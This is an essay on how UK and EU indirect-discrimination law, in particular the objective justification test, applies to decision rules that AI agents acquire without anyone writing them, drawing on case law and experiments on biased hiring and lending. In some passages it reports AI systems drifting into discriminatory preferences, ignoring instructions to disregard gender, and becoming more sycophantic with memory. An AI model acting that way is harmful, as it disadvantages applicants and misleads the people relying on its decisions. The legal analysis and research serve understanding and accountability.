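# Applying the objective justification test to decision rules that AI agents develop themselves

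## The legal test, and why an agent's unwritten rule strains it

Objective justification is a defence in discrimination law. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, a rule that is the same for everyone can still be unlawful if it puts people of one sex, race, religion or other protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation may keep the rule only by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Judges and legislators developed this defence for rules that people had drafted, or at least knew they were following, such as a minimum height for police recruits, a pension scheme that left out part-time staff, or an exam that employees had to pass before promotion. Organisations now also leave decisions to AI agents, systems that make decisions or take actions over many steps with little human direction. An agent can settle into a regular way of deciding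 that no person wrote down, and the people it disadvantages have the same right to demand a justification.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or age. A hotel that keeps its double-bedded rooms for married heterosexual couples discriminates directly against gay couples. In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), a UK Supreme Court case about a promotion test for civil servants, Lady Hale cited this example from an earlier case and added that a claimant need not show a hostile motive. An employer that discriminates directly has almost no defence. EU law allows direct discrimination only on grounds listed in the legislation, with wider exceptions for age, according to Tobler's report for the European Commission, *Indirect discrimination under Directives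 2000/43 and 2000/78* (2022). UK law makes a similar allowance for age.

Indirect discrimination involves a rule that applies to everyone. In 2007 the Greek police required all candidates for their training schools to be at least 1.70 m tall without shoes. Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 m tall, so the police station returned her application papers. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no direct discrimination, because the rule treated all candidates identically. But the Greek court had found that many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 m, so the rule was indirectly discriminatory unless Greece could justify it.

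In Britain the ban on indirect discrimination covers eight characteristics, which Acas, the public body that advises workplaces, lists as age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The definition stands in section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, where the letter A means the organisation and B the person who complains. A discriminates by applying to B a "provision, criterion or practice", which lawyers shorten to PCP, if four elements are present:

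- A applies the PCP, or would apply it, to people who do not share B's characteristic.
- The PCP "puts, or would put" people who do share it "at a particular disadvantage" compared with the others.
- B suffers that disadvantage, or would suffer it.
- A cannot prove that the PCP is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on the equal treatment of men and women at work, similarly defines indirect discrimination as occurring where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is "objectively justified by a legitimate aim" and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Related directives use the same formula for race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The EU definition has no separate element for the individual claimant, but otherwise the two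 match closely. The directive expressly covers selection criteria for jobs.

Neither definition mentions intention. Lady Hale pointed out that direct discrimination needs a causal link between the treatment and the protected characteristic, while indirect discrimination needs one between the PCP and the disadvantage. A claimant does not have to explain why the rule disadvantages the group. The first three elements are therefore fairly easy to apply to a rule that nobody designed or fully understands. The fourth is harder, and the organisation bears the burden of proof on it.

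### The four questions

The words "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim" pack four questions together:

1. Is the aim legitimate?
2. Does the rule actually serve the aim? Lawyers call this suitability, and it corresponds to "appropriate" in the directives.
3. Could the organisation reach the aim by another reasonable means that disadvantages the group less? This is the question of necessity.
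4. Is the harm that remains in proportion to what the rule achieves?

The height case shows how a court works through them. The judges accepted Greece's aim of having an effective police force, but found a much weaker link between that aim and a minimum height of 1.70 m. Some police work, such as directing traffic or helping members of the public, does not clearly call for much physical force. Even if all of it did, the judges saw no necessary connection between being strong enough for the job and being a certain height. Greek practice also undermined the rule. Until 2003 the police had set a lower minimum of 1.65 m for women, and the armed forces, port police and coast guard admitted women from 1.60 m. The judges added that testing candidates' physical ability would achieve the same aim with less harm. They left the final findings to the Greek court, but their guidance gave it little room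 to uphold the rule.

A rule that has failed on suitability and necessity does not need weighing, so the judges did not ask whether the harm was proportionate. Tobler writes that the EU Court mentions this last step only occasionally, and the directives contain no separate wording for it. British courts give it more attention, and the leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012).

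Most defendants meet the aim requirement. The EU Court accepts aims fairly readily, although an employer must show a genuine need and cannot rely on saving money alone. The court is much stricter about the means. Lady Hale wrote that "there is no shame" in having to answer the four questions, and gave fitness standards for firefighters as an example of a rule that an employer may have very good reasons to keep.

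### Bilka, and EU rulings in British courts

The European form of the test comes from a pension dispute. Karin Weber von Hartz had worked part-time for the German retailer Bilka, whose company pension scheme required fifteen years of full-time work. She argued that the scheme discriminated against women, who were more likely to work part-time. Bilka answered that it wanted to employ as few part-timers as possible. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986), the European Court of Justice held that such a policy could justify the exclusion if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and the means were appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. It left the German court to decide whether these conditions were met. It also did not require employers to design their pension schemes around the difficulties of people with family responsibilities.

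The idea was older. One precursor, according to Tobler, was the US Supreme Court's 1971 judgment in *Griggs v Duke Power*, from which American disparate impact law grew. The EU directives took the requirement that the means be appropriate and necessary from the case law. In 2003 the UK amended its sex and race legislation to match, using the phrase "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", which the Equality Act kept.

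Since the UK left the EU, the weight of an EU Court ruling in British courts has depended on when the Court gave it and when the events in the case took place. Judgments from before 2021 were given a status similar to that of English Court of Appeal decisions, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's briefing *Equality Act 2010 to be amended from 1 January 2024*. British courts may take later judgments into account but are not bound by them. For some years, British judges still had to interpret domestic legislation in line with EU case law as far as its wording allowed. That duty no longer applies to events on or after 1 January 2024, as Global Compliance News' *United Kingdom EAT confirms associative indirect discrimination claims are permitted* (2024) reports.

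The government wrote some of the EU-derived rules into the Equality Act to avoid losing protection on that date. According to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* to the change, one of these rules covers a person who lacks the protected characteristic but suffers substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it. Such a person can now claim under a new section 19A. Foot Anstey, another law firm, says in its note *Indirect discrimination* that this significantly widens the pool of possible claimants.

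The four questions have changed little. *Bilka* and *Kalliri* both predate 2021, and the wording of section 19 contains the substance of the test whatever the status of EU law. If British and EU law diverge, it will probably be over new EU rulings, including any on automated decisions, which a British tribunal can consider but need not follow.

### The shortlisting agent

In an invented example, a company recruiting for customer-support jobs uses an AI agent, here called the shortlisting agent, to choose whom to interview. The agent screens the applications, sends applicants a message in the evening and decides whom to invite. It also keeps notes on which past invitees the recruiters liked. Over time it has come to favour people who answer the evening message within two hours. No manager or engineer put reply speed into its instructions or its code. The recruiters have little reason to notice,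 because they meet only the people the agent invites.

The two-hour preference is an emergent policy, meaning a regular way of deciding that an agent acquired through training, memory or interaction and that no person wrote down. In machine learning, "policy" usually means whatever determines which action a system takes in each situation. The word does not imply, as it would in an office, that anyone agreed on the policy.

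Section 19 applies to the company as A, even though software made the selection. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) writes of AI systems in general that, whatever the system decides, "it was an organisation that decided to use AI for that task". Suppose women tend to answer the evening message later than men, for instance because more of them are looking after children then. The preference puts women at a disadvantage, and a mother who replied at ten o'clock and lost her chance of an interview has suffered that disadvantage. A father who was putting his own children to bed may also have a claim, under section 19A.

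At first the defence looks much like the one in the height case. The company's aim of hiring people who will answer customers promptly is sensible. Inferring from a quick evening reply to a recruiter that someone will be prompt during a paid shift is about as doubtful as inferring physical ability from height. The company might instead be able to use a short exercise in answering customers' questions, as the Greek police could have used physical tests.

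### A rule that nobody chose

The agent's rule differs in its origin. The Greek government could tell the judges what the height rule was for, because ministers had adopted it, and Bilka could say why it wanted fewer part-time workers. In 1986 the European Court told national judges to examine "the grounds put forward by an employer to explain the adoption" of the practice in question. The Court took for granted that somebody had adopted the practice. Nobody adopted the two-hour preference, so any reason the company gives a tribunal about promptness is one it thought of after finding out what its agent was doing.

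How much this matters depends on what "objective" means. On one view, the company's state of mind is irrelevant. The tribunal considers the rule, the need and the alternatives, so a rule that arose by accident can pass as well as one that a board debated for months. The English Court of Appeal's decision in *Hardys and Hansons v Lax* (2005) gives this view some support. The court held that a tribunal must judge the practice for itself and allow the employer no margin of appreciation, which gives the employer's opinion of the rule less weight.

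However, Tobler concludes from the EU Court's case law that a rule is suitable only if the organisation pursues the aim genuinely, consistently and systematically. It is hard to see how a company could pursue an aim through a rule it does not know about. The company would have to argue that it pursued prompt service through the agent as a whole, and that the two-hour preference was one of the ways the agent tried to provide it. A tribunal might accept that, but the four questions concern the rule that harmed the claimant, and a good reason for using an agent is not automatically a good reason for everything the agent does.

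Earlier automated systems caused less trouble on this point because someone normally had to specify what the system should look for. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that sorts applications with AI and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition disadvantages them, even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects. The definition may be bad, but a manager chose it and a tribunal can ask why. The nearest equivalent in the shortlisting agent's history is the decision to let it learn from the recruiters' preferences. The company could defend that decision without saying anything about the two hours.

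Human workplaces also have unwritten habits, and the word "practice" in section 19 is broad enough to cover many of them. But a recruiter who has gradually come to prefer candidates who reply quickly can testify and answer questions about that preference.

### A rule that may have changed

The Greek height requirement was written in a presidential decree. The judges could read it as it had been in 2007 and see from the earlier law what it had replaced. The shortlisting agent's notes, by contrast, grow with every round of recruitment. By the time a tribunal hears a rejected applicant's claim, the agent may have tightened its preference to replies within one hour, switched to some other sign of eagerness, or dropped reply speed. Unless the company kept a record of the agent as it was when it rejected her, it may be unable to reproduce the decision it has to defend.

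Courts have already assessed rules that were changing. Alongside *Essop*, the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Mr Naeem, an imam employed as a prison chaplain. The Prison Service paid chaplains on a scale that took seventeen years to climb. It had put Muslim chaplains on salaries only from 2002, so on average they were lower on the scale than their Christian colleagues. By the time of the claim, the Prison Service was already shortening the scale, aiming for six years. Lady Hale held that the tribunal had to ask whether the steps towards the new scale were proportionate, and whether another approach would have removed the disadvantage sooner, rather than whether the original scale could be justified.

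That reasoning suits a change that management has planned. The Prison Service knew how it wanted its pay scale to change and was trying to get there by agreement with the trade union, so a tribunal could compare its steps with other ways of reaching the same goal. The shortlisting agent's preference shifts as its notes accumulate, and nobody has set a goal for that shift. A company may answer all four questions well in the spring, but by the autumn its agent may no longer apply the rule that those answers justified.

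## How an agent acquires a decision rule nobody wrote

Anyone who has to defend or challenge an agent's rule must first find it, and where to look depends on how the agent acquired it. An agent can acquire a rule from the data its developer trained it on, from instructions and notes that build up while it works, from rewards for its past decisions, from exchanges with other agents, or from a combination of these. The shortlisting agent's two-hour preference probably came from its notes about which invitees the recruiters liked, but the underlying model may already have associated quick replies with keenness.

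Each route leaves a different record, which a company may need at a tribunal long afterwards. The experiments on all four routes used invented applicants or old public datasets, not live recruitment or lending systems, so they are evidence that agents can acquire rules in these ways but not of how often they do.

### Patterns absorbed in training

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually pre-train a base model on general text, then post-train it with examples of good answers and with ratings or rewards until it follows instructions well. Either stage can leave the model with a tendency that no developer specified, and every company that uses the model gets that tendency too.

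Such a tendency need not reflect what people want. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave two language models reports of how other people had behaved. The models followed the crowd even when the reports clearly did not indicate what those people preferred. The researchers warn that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling once models learn from them.

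In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) measured how each training stage affects hiring decisions. They tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. Using American data on job adverts and career profiles, they generated 760 comparisons, ten for each of 76 occupations. In each comparison, the model chose which of two plausible applicants to call back for a vacancy. The researchers made eight versions of one applicant, changing only the name and graduation date to suggest a black or white man or woman aged either 35 and under or 45 and over. They ran every version twenty times on every model.

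Post-training made the models better at matching people to jobs. Job-related traits such as skills and past job titles explained 16.5% of the variation in callback rates, against 9.3% for the base models. But post-training also lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. It also made the models agree with one another more, so more applicants were rejected by nearly all of them. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models call that person back less than half the time. The share of such applicants rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% among the eight demographic groups. Age accounted for most of the difference, with the older groups averaging 20.1% and the younger ones 14.5%.

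Most of the overall rise in exclusion came from closer agreement about who was better qualified, which an employer would welcome. The demographic cues accounted only for the differences between groups. The spread between groups widened from 5.4 points among the base models to 9.5 points, although the worst-treated group's exclusion rate fell from nearly three times the best-treated group's to less than twice. The profiles were much thinner than real CVs, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the percentages can't be applied to any particular employer's system.

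An instruction may not override a model's trained tendency. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-format CVs and found that all five favoured women, and continued to do so after the researchers explicitly told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Removing the name from the CV eliminated nearly all of the bias. The rule the models applied differed from their written instructions, so a company that produces only its instructions has not yet shown a tribunal what its agent does.

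Equal results for each group don't show that a model evaluates every group the same way. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, inferred from a model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute of an applicant. Average discrimination against minority groups was minimal, but the model weighted the same signals of productivity differently for different demographic groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a signal in models' internal activity that corresponds to expertise and showed that altering it changes hiring decisions. The signals that influence hiring differed between groups even though hiring rates did not differ significantly.

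Training leaves its record in the model itself. A company that buys access to a model seldom sees the training data, so its staff cannot trace a tendency to its source. They can, however, resubmit an application to the same model with one detail altered, as Bone and colleagues did, and see whether the answer changes. This works only if the company recorded which version it used and the supplier still offers it. Answers also vary between runs, so rerunning a disputed decision once proves little.

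### Instructions and notes that pile up in use

A deployed language model usually stays as its developer left it, but the text it receives before each decision changes. Staff add instructions as problems come up, and many agents also keep a memory. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes this memory in personal assistants already in use, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The assistant writes notes to a file that persists between sessions, and the software includes that file in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start. The agent's own notes therefore reach the model with its instructions, whether or not anyone has approved them.

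The shortlisting agent could have developed its two-hour preference gradually. The recruiters like a few of the first people they interview, and the agent writes a note that these people answered the evening message quickly. The model reads this note in the next round, so the agent invites more quick repliers. The recruiters like some of them too, and the agent adds to the note. After several rounds, a remark about a few people has become a description of a strong candidate.

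*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a similar process memory bias. An agent infers once that somebody is "likely low income" and treats this as fact in every later dealing with that person, though no record ever contained it. A request to correct one's personal data leaves the inference in place. The shortlisting agent's note concerns a type of applicant instead of one individual, so a rejected applicant is even less likely to think of asking for it.

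True memories can distort decisions as well. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested assistants whose stored memories were accurate and came from ordinary use, and found that they applied these memories to unrelated tasks. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the assistants failed 19.3% of the time on average without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with it. The tests did not involve recruitment. If the effect holds there, even accurate notes about what recruiters like could lead an agent to depart from the job criteria.

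Of the four routes, this one can leave the most readable record, because instructions and notes are ordinary text. But the agent keeps rewriting its notes, so the company needs dated copies. These copies, the model and the tools available to the agent together make up a policy version, which is the agent as it stood in a stated period. Even a complete copy is only evidence of the rule. For example, a note that good candidates reply quickly does not show how much a slow reply counts against a candidate with better experience.

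### Learning from rewards

An agent can also learn by trial and error. It acts, receives a score that engineers call a reward, and shifts towards actions that scored well. It must then choose between repeating what has worked (exploitation) and trying something less familiar to learn from it (exploration). An agent that explores too little can settle on a rule because some actions happened to score well early on.

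Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, showed this with a hiring game that psychologists first used on people. The player advises the mayor of an invented city. In each of forty rounds, one applicant from each of four made-up groups applies for a job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor. The player picks one, learns whether the hire succeeded, and scores a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so no group is better suited to any job than another.

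The researchers measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different kinds of work. Their index is 0 when each group's hires are spread evenly over four classes of job and 2 when each group ends up in a single class. Fair random assignment scores 0.25, because forty random hires don't spread perfectly evenly. Human players scored 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Which group ended up in which kind of job varied from run to run, about as much for the models as for people. This suggests that the pattern came from chance successes early in the run and not from the training data.

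These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. There is little reason to expect the replacements to sort the groups less, since within each model family the newer and larger versions sorted them more. Asking the models to be fair reduced the sorting only some of the time. Changing the reward worked best. When the mayor paid an extra bonus for variety in hiring, nearly all the models except Google's Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment would.

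The players in the game knew almost nothing about the applicants except their group, and a real employer whose agent chose on that basis would face a claim of direct discrimination. A recruitment agent normally has much more information. Wu, Liu and colleagues ran a second game, about placing refugees in cities, in which they also gave the models each person's age and education. Most of the models then sorted less by ethnic group, and the researchers concluded that models can use other features to explain the results they see. Reply speed could be such a feature. If the first few popular invitees happened to answer quickly, an agent that explores little will keep inviting people who answer quickly, and the mothers who reply at ten o'clock will get fewer invitations.

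The reward is usually written down, because somebody has to decide what counts as success, but the rule the agent learned from it is not. To reconstruct the rule, a company needs a log of the agent's decisions and their results, in order. If learning changed the model's internal settings, the company also needs a copy of the model from before and after each update. Retraining the agent from scratch is no substitute, because chance differences early in learning would probably produce a different rule.

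### Learning only from the people selected

However the agent learns, a selection system's log shows outcomes only for the people it selected, so mistakes about those it rejected never show. This is called selective feedback. For example, suppose a lender earns £400 on a loan that is repaid and loses £1,600 on one that is not. It breaks even when 80% of customers repay, since 0.8 × £400 equals 0.2 × £1,600, and its agent turns down any type of applicant whose recorded repayment rate is lower.

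The lender's files contain ten loans to people who recently moved to the country, and seven of the ten repaid. The agent estimates their repayment rate at 70% and stops lending to them. If the true rate is 85%, the lender gives up an average of £100 on every recent arrival it refuses, because 0.85 × £400 minus 0.15 × £1,600 is £100. The lender never finds out, because people who are refused have no loans to repay, so the record stays at seven out of ten however many apply.

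The opposite mistake corrects itself. If luck had made a poor risk look good, the agent would have kept lending, and the resulting defaults would have lowered its estimate. Only the unfair refusals last. When the true repayment rate is 85%, the recorded rate falls below 80% by chance about 18% of the time with ten loans on file, but only about 7% of the time with a hundred. The people the lender has served least are therefore the most likely to be refused by accident and to go on being refused.

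Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, place this problem among six kinds of uncertainty that enter such a system at different stages:

1. Desired state: how much of the existing inequality the organisation ought to correct.
2. Representation: how far the data are skewed compared with the population.
3. Measurement: how well the recorded features capture what the organisation wants to know.
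4. Model: how close the model is to the best one available.
5. Prediction: how sure the model can be about a particular applicant.
6. Feedback: what would have happened to the people it turned down.

The researchers simulated 20,000 loan applicants from a majority and a minority group, and built in different kinds of bias. They couldn't use real lending data because it doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the first quarter, the simulated lender had the outcome for every applicant. After that, it updated its model each quarter using only the loans it had granted. The updates ran until the tenth quarter according to the text, but the list of settings has eight rounds.

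They compared this plain lender with four alternatives. Three granted some loans to borderline applicants to learn from the results. One picked these applicants at random, another favoured those more likely to repay, and the third chose from those whose predicted repayment was too uncertain to place clearly above or below the cut-off. The fourth trained the model on estimated results for refused applicants as well as the actual results of loans, without making any experimental loans.

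In the abstract and main text, Lee and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer lending with little or no loss of profit, and mainly credit the method that estimates results for refused applicants. That method did bring the two groups' approval rates closer together when the bias was in the repayment outcomes themselves. But the appendix shows that it was consistently the least profitable across the full range of conditions, and that it ranked worst on fairness when the data contained a distorted proxy for applicants' resources. The method that favoured likelier repayers made the most profit in nearly every condition, more than the plain lender. No method was fairest in every condition. The simulation supports the limited claim that a lender which learns about the people it would otherwise refuse can sometimes treat groups more equally and earn more. It doesn't show whether a company can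 justify experimental decisions to the people they affect, and Lee and colleagues accept that exploration may treat similar applicants differently.

The shortlisting agent has the same blind spot. The recruiters never meet the slow repliers it rejects, so its notes cannot mention one who turned out well. The company's data will then seem to support the preference, because nearly all its good recruits replied within two hours. But so did nearly everyone it interviewed. The log records every rejection but not how any of those applicants would have performed. Unless the company invites some people against the agent's preference, or finds evidence elsewhere, it has nothing to compare its successful recruits with.

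### Several agents deciding together

Companies can also divide a decision among agents, with one reading CVs, another questioning its assessment and a third deciding. The group may then behave in a way that no member does alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let populations of language-model agents interact without central direction. The agents settled on shared conventions, and strong collective biases emerged even when individual agents showed none. These biases affected which convention the group adopted and did not involve unfair treatment of people.

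In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in financial decisions. They built twenty groups, each made up of three different language models. Twelve groups predicted from census-type data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight judged credit risk from a German bank's old records. The models in each group saw one another's answers and argued until they agreed, for at most five rounds. The researchers measured bias mainly as the differences between men and women in accuracy and in several kinds of error.

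In one group, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 when they worked alone. Together they had a gap of 0.133 under one discussion format and 0.136 under another, both larger than any member's own gap. Another trio had a smaller gap than its least biased member. Over all the groups, the accuracy gap typically shrank a little after discussion, by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. In the worst 5% of comparisons it grew by 38% or more on income and 45% or more on credit, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. All three models in the first group were already biased, so the experiment shows that discussion can increase bias unpredictably, not that it can create bias where there was none. Accuracy gaps are also less relevant to section 19 than gaps in who gets the loan. Still, a lender can't tell how the group will behave from a supplier's test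 of each model.

Interaction can also suppress bias. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed some agents to favour male or female students in borderline predictions of who would pass a course. They then measured how far the final predictions moved towards the favoured sex. When only the predicting agent had the biased instruction, adding a conventional statistical model and a judging agent to settle disagreements cut this movement by 74% on average.

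The protection weakened when every agent was biased. With Google's Gemini 3, biasing each of three agents separately moved the predictions by 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188, while biasing all three at once moved them by 0.366. On the mathematics course data, the joint effect was larger than the sum for only two of the five models in the three-agent system and smaller for the other three, although the abstract presents it as a general finding that joint bias exceeds the sum of its parts.

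In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers gave one member of a simulated hiring panel a stereotype for two rounds. The bias spread to the whole panel and remained after they removed the stereotype from that member. A company that finds and corrects a faulty agent may therefore still have the fault in its other agents.

The way agents are connected affects how far an error spreads. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) took networks of five agents and replaced one or more answers with an answer that depended only on the person's sex. For example, when the question was whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, the planted answer was always yes for a man and no for a woman. Chains, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's answer, were among the most easily disturbed networks. Networks in which most or all of the agents exchanged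 answers and then voted were much less affected. In one chain, the replacement changed up to 20% of final decisions, but a standard measure of fairness between the sexes barely moved because the changes largely cancelled out across the groups. A person could therefore lose a job or a loan because of the fault without it showing in the company's group statistics.

Agents working in a group produce plenty of text because they have to exchange messages. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much of it a company could keep. They ran simulated hiring committees on controlled variants of real, anonymised CVs and stored 311,494 records, with each agent's private assessment, public argument, scores, requests for further checks and votes. The committees hired people with and without career gaps at similar rates. Yet with one model, private assessments flagged signs related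 to a gap for 94% of candidates who had one and 32% of those who did not. This extra suspicion was visible only in the intermediate records. In a live system, it might well fall more often on women who had taken time out for children.

Those records have limits as evidence. The researchers asked the agents to write private assessments, and they caution that these do not reveal the model's actual reasoning and that the request may have changed how the agents behaved. In the experiments of Chataigner and colleagues, some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decision in the biased direction, treating as insufficient the evidence they had accepted for a woman a moment earlier. A company that keeps every message will know what its agents wrote and how they voted, but it still has to compare the decisions themselves to learn which rule the agents followed.

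## Stating which rule is being judged

The four questions apply to a PCP, so somebody has to put that PCP into words. The Greek police had settled the wording of their height rule before anyone complained. An agent's conduct has no official wording, so a company may not know what it has to justify even if it has kept every note, log and model version its agent produced, and each side will propose a wording that suits it. The wording determines whose results the tribunal compares, which aim the company can rely on and what counts as an alternative.

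### Three descriptions of the same conduct

If the mother who answered the evening message at ten o'clock brings a claim in Britain, she proposes the PCP, and the tribunal decides whether the company applied it.

She could challenge the decision to use the agent at all. She would have to show that the company put its applicants through the agent and that women did worse than men as a result, which she could do from the company's overall figures without knowing how the agent works. The company would then have to justify automated shortlisting. Its aim might be to handle more applications than its recruiters can read, and the alternatives would be hiring more recruiters or using different software.

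A description this broad can help the company, which can talk about speed and consistency without mentioning the two hours. Figures for a whole year mix months when the agent favoured quick replies with months when it did not, so a serious disadvantage in the spring can fail to show up in the average. A claimant can also misuse the broad description by blaming the agent for gaps that arose elsewhere, such as in the recruiters' choices after the interviews.

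She could instead challenge a policy version, meaning the agent's whole way of deciding in a stated period. She would have to show that the agent used this version to decide her application and that women did worse under it. Under *Essop*, she would not have to show which part of it caused the difference. The civil servants in that case challenged the promotion test as a whole, although nobody knew why older and minority ethnic candidates failed it more often. The company would have to justify the whole version as it actually worked. It would also have to answer the suggestion that another version, perhaps one without the notes, would have chosen equally good staff with less harm to women.

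Here the company can manipulate the period by treating every nightly addition to the notes as a new version, which cuts its applicants into groups too small to show any disadvantage. A balanced overall result can also hide a harmful rule. An agent that favours quick replies might also favour experience in care work, which more women have, and so produce a balanced shortlist while still turning away mothers who reply late. The US Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *Connecticut v Teal* (1982). The state required employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor, and 54% of the Black candidates passed against 80% of the white ones. Connecticut then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones and argued that the final result was fair. The Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the Black candidates who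 failed it had still lost their chance at promotion.

The narrowest way to describe the rule is as a single learned regularity, such as favouring applicants who reply within two hours. The claimant would have to show that the regularity existed when the company rejected her, that it put women at a disadvantage and that she replied late. To find it, she would need logs and experiments that usually only the company can provide. If she succeeds, the company's defence is harder than under any broader description, because it must justify the two-hour preference itself and not the agent as a whole.

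A claimant can abuse a narrow description by searching thousands of decisions for any feature that happens to separate men from women and calling it a rule. The company can insist that no such rule exists because the agent weighs everything together. It can also delete the preference and say the matter is settled while the agent starts relying on a similar sign, such as how soon people open the message.

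Either side can also build its argument into the wording of the rule. Describing the two-hour preference as "preferring applicants who are responsive to customers" assumes the link between reply speed and good service that the company has to prove. The wording should describe only what the agent could observe and what it did.

### When conduct amounts to a practice

Some conduct is too isolated to count as a PCP under any description. The leading English authority is *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020). Mr Ishola, a customer services administrator with depression and migraines, went on long-term sick leave after Transport for London rejected a grievance. He later made further complaints, and Transport for London dismissed him on medical grounds before it had finished dealing with them. *Can a one-off decision amount to a PCP?* (Clarke, 2020) recounts his argument that the employer had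 a practice of requiring him to return to work without a proper investigation of his grievances. The employment tribunal found only a one-off act in the employer's dealings with one person, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

Ishola's claim concerned the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, but Lady Justice Simler held that "provision, criterion or practice" (PCP) has the same meaning in indirect discrimination. In the central passage, quoted by Goudie (2020) in *Disability Discrimination*, she says that all three words suggest "a state of affairs", however informal. That state of affairs must show what the employer generally does in such cases, or how the next one "would be treated". The employer need not have applied the practice to anyone else, but a tribunal should not turn every unfair decision into a PCP "by a process of abstraction".

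Earlier cases show when a decision about one person counts as a PCP. British Airways would let an employee cut her hours to 75% but not to 50%. This was a discretionary decision about one person, but Simler accepted it as a PCP because the airline would have decided the same way for others in her position. Clarke adds the case of a school that dismissed a teacher for staying married to a man convicted of making indecent images of children. The situation had never come up before, but the school made clear that it would treat anyone else the same way. By contrast, incompetence in handling one transaction did not count as a practice in *Carphone Warehouse v Martin* (2013).

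In these cases the tribunal had to infer from people's words and past conduct what they would do next time. With an agent, a company that has saved the policy version can submit a similar application to it and see the result. If the company did not save it, the claimant can still point to how the agent treated other applicants in the same period.

### Agents that decide partly by chance or keep changing

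An agent at another firm might draw lots among applicants it rates about equally, but give quick repliers two tickets and slow repliers one. The firm can argue that nothing shows how a similar case "would be treated", because two identical applicants may get opposite results. On that view, each rejection is a separate event, as in *Ishola*. The claimant can answer that Simler also spoke of how similar cases are "generally" treated. This agent generally treats slow repliers worse, and the weighting of the tickets is the state of affairs.

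The claimant's answer seems right. A draw with equal tickets would also be a practice, but it would favour no group, so her claim would fail for lack of a disadvantage. Most agents contain some randomness, because a language model usually picks each word partly by chance. A tendency that persists over many decisions fits Simler's definition, whereas one misread CV is closer to the incompetence in *Carphone Warehouse*.

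A rule that keeps changing is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent favours replies within two hours one week, replies within one hour the next, and long replies the week after. The company's best argument relies on Simler's description of a practice as "some form of continuum", the way things generally are or will be done. By the time anyone complains, the agent no longer works that way, and the next applicant will meet a different preference. If every fluctuation were a practice, the word "practice" would add nothing, which was her objection to treating all one-off decisions as PCPs.

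However, *Ishola* sets no minimum duration for a rule. Mr Ishola lost because nothing showed that Transport for London would treat anyone else the same way. The agent whose criteria drifted applied its preference to every applicant that week, so the claimant can compare herself with real people. If a rule had to outlast the complaint, an employer could escape section 19 by changing its criteria after every round. She can also challenge the company's arrangement for letting the agent rewrite its own criteria, since that arrangement stays constant.

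If the agent decided many applications under the same preference, the claimant has the better argument that this preference is the rule being judged, even if it lasted only a week. If preferences change so fast that each applies to only a handful of people, she would do better to challenge a policy version covering a longer period or the arrangement for updating it. The prison chaplains' pay case supports challenging the updating arrangement, since Lady Hale examined the steps by which the employer was changing its pay scale.

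### The American rule for inseparable processes

US law starts from a narrow description of the rule being judged. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination by race, sex and religion, requires a claimant to show that each particular practice she challenges causes a disparate impact. Under an exception Congress added in 1991, the court may treat the employer's whole decision process as one practice if she demonstrates that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

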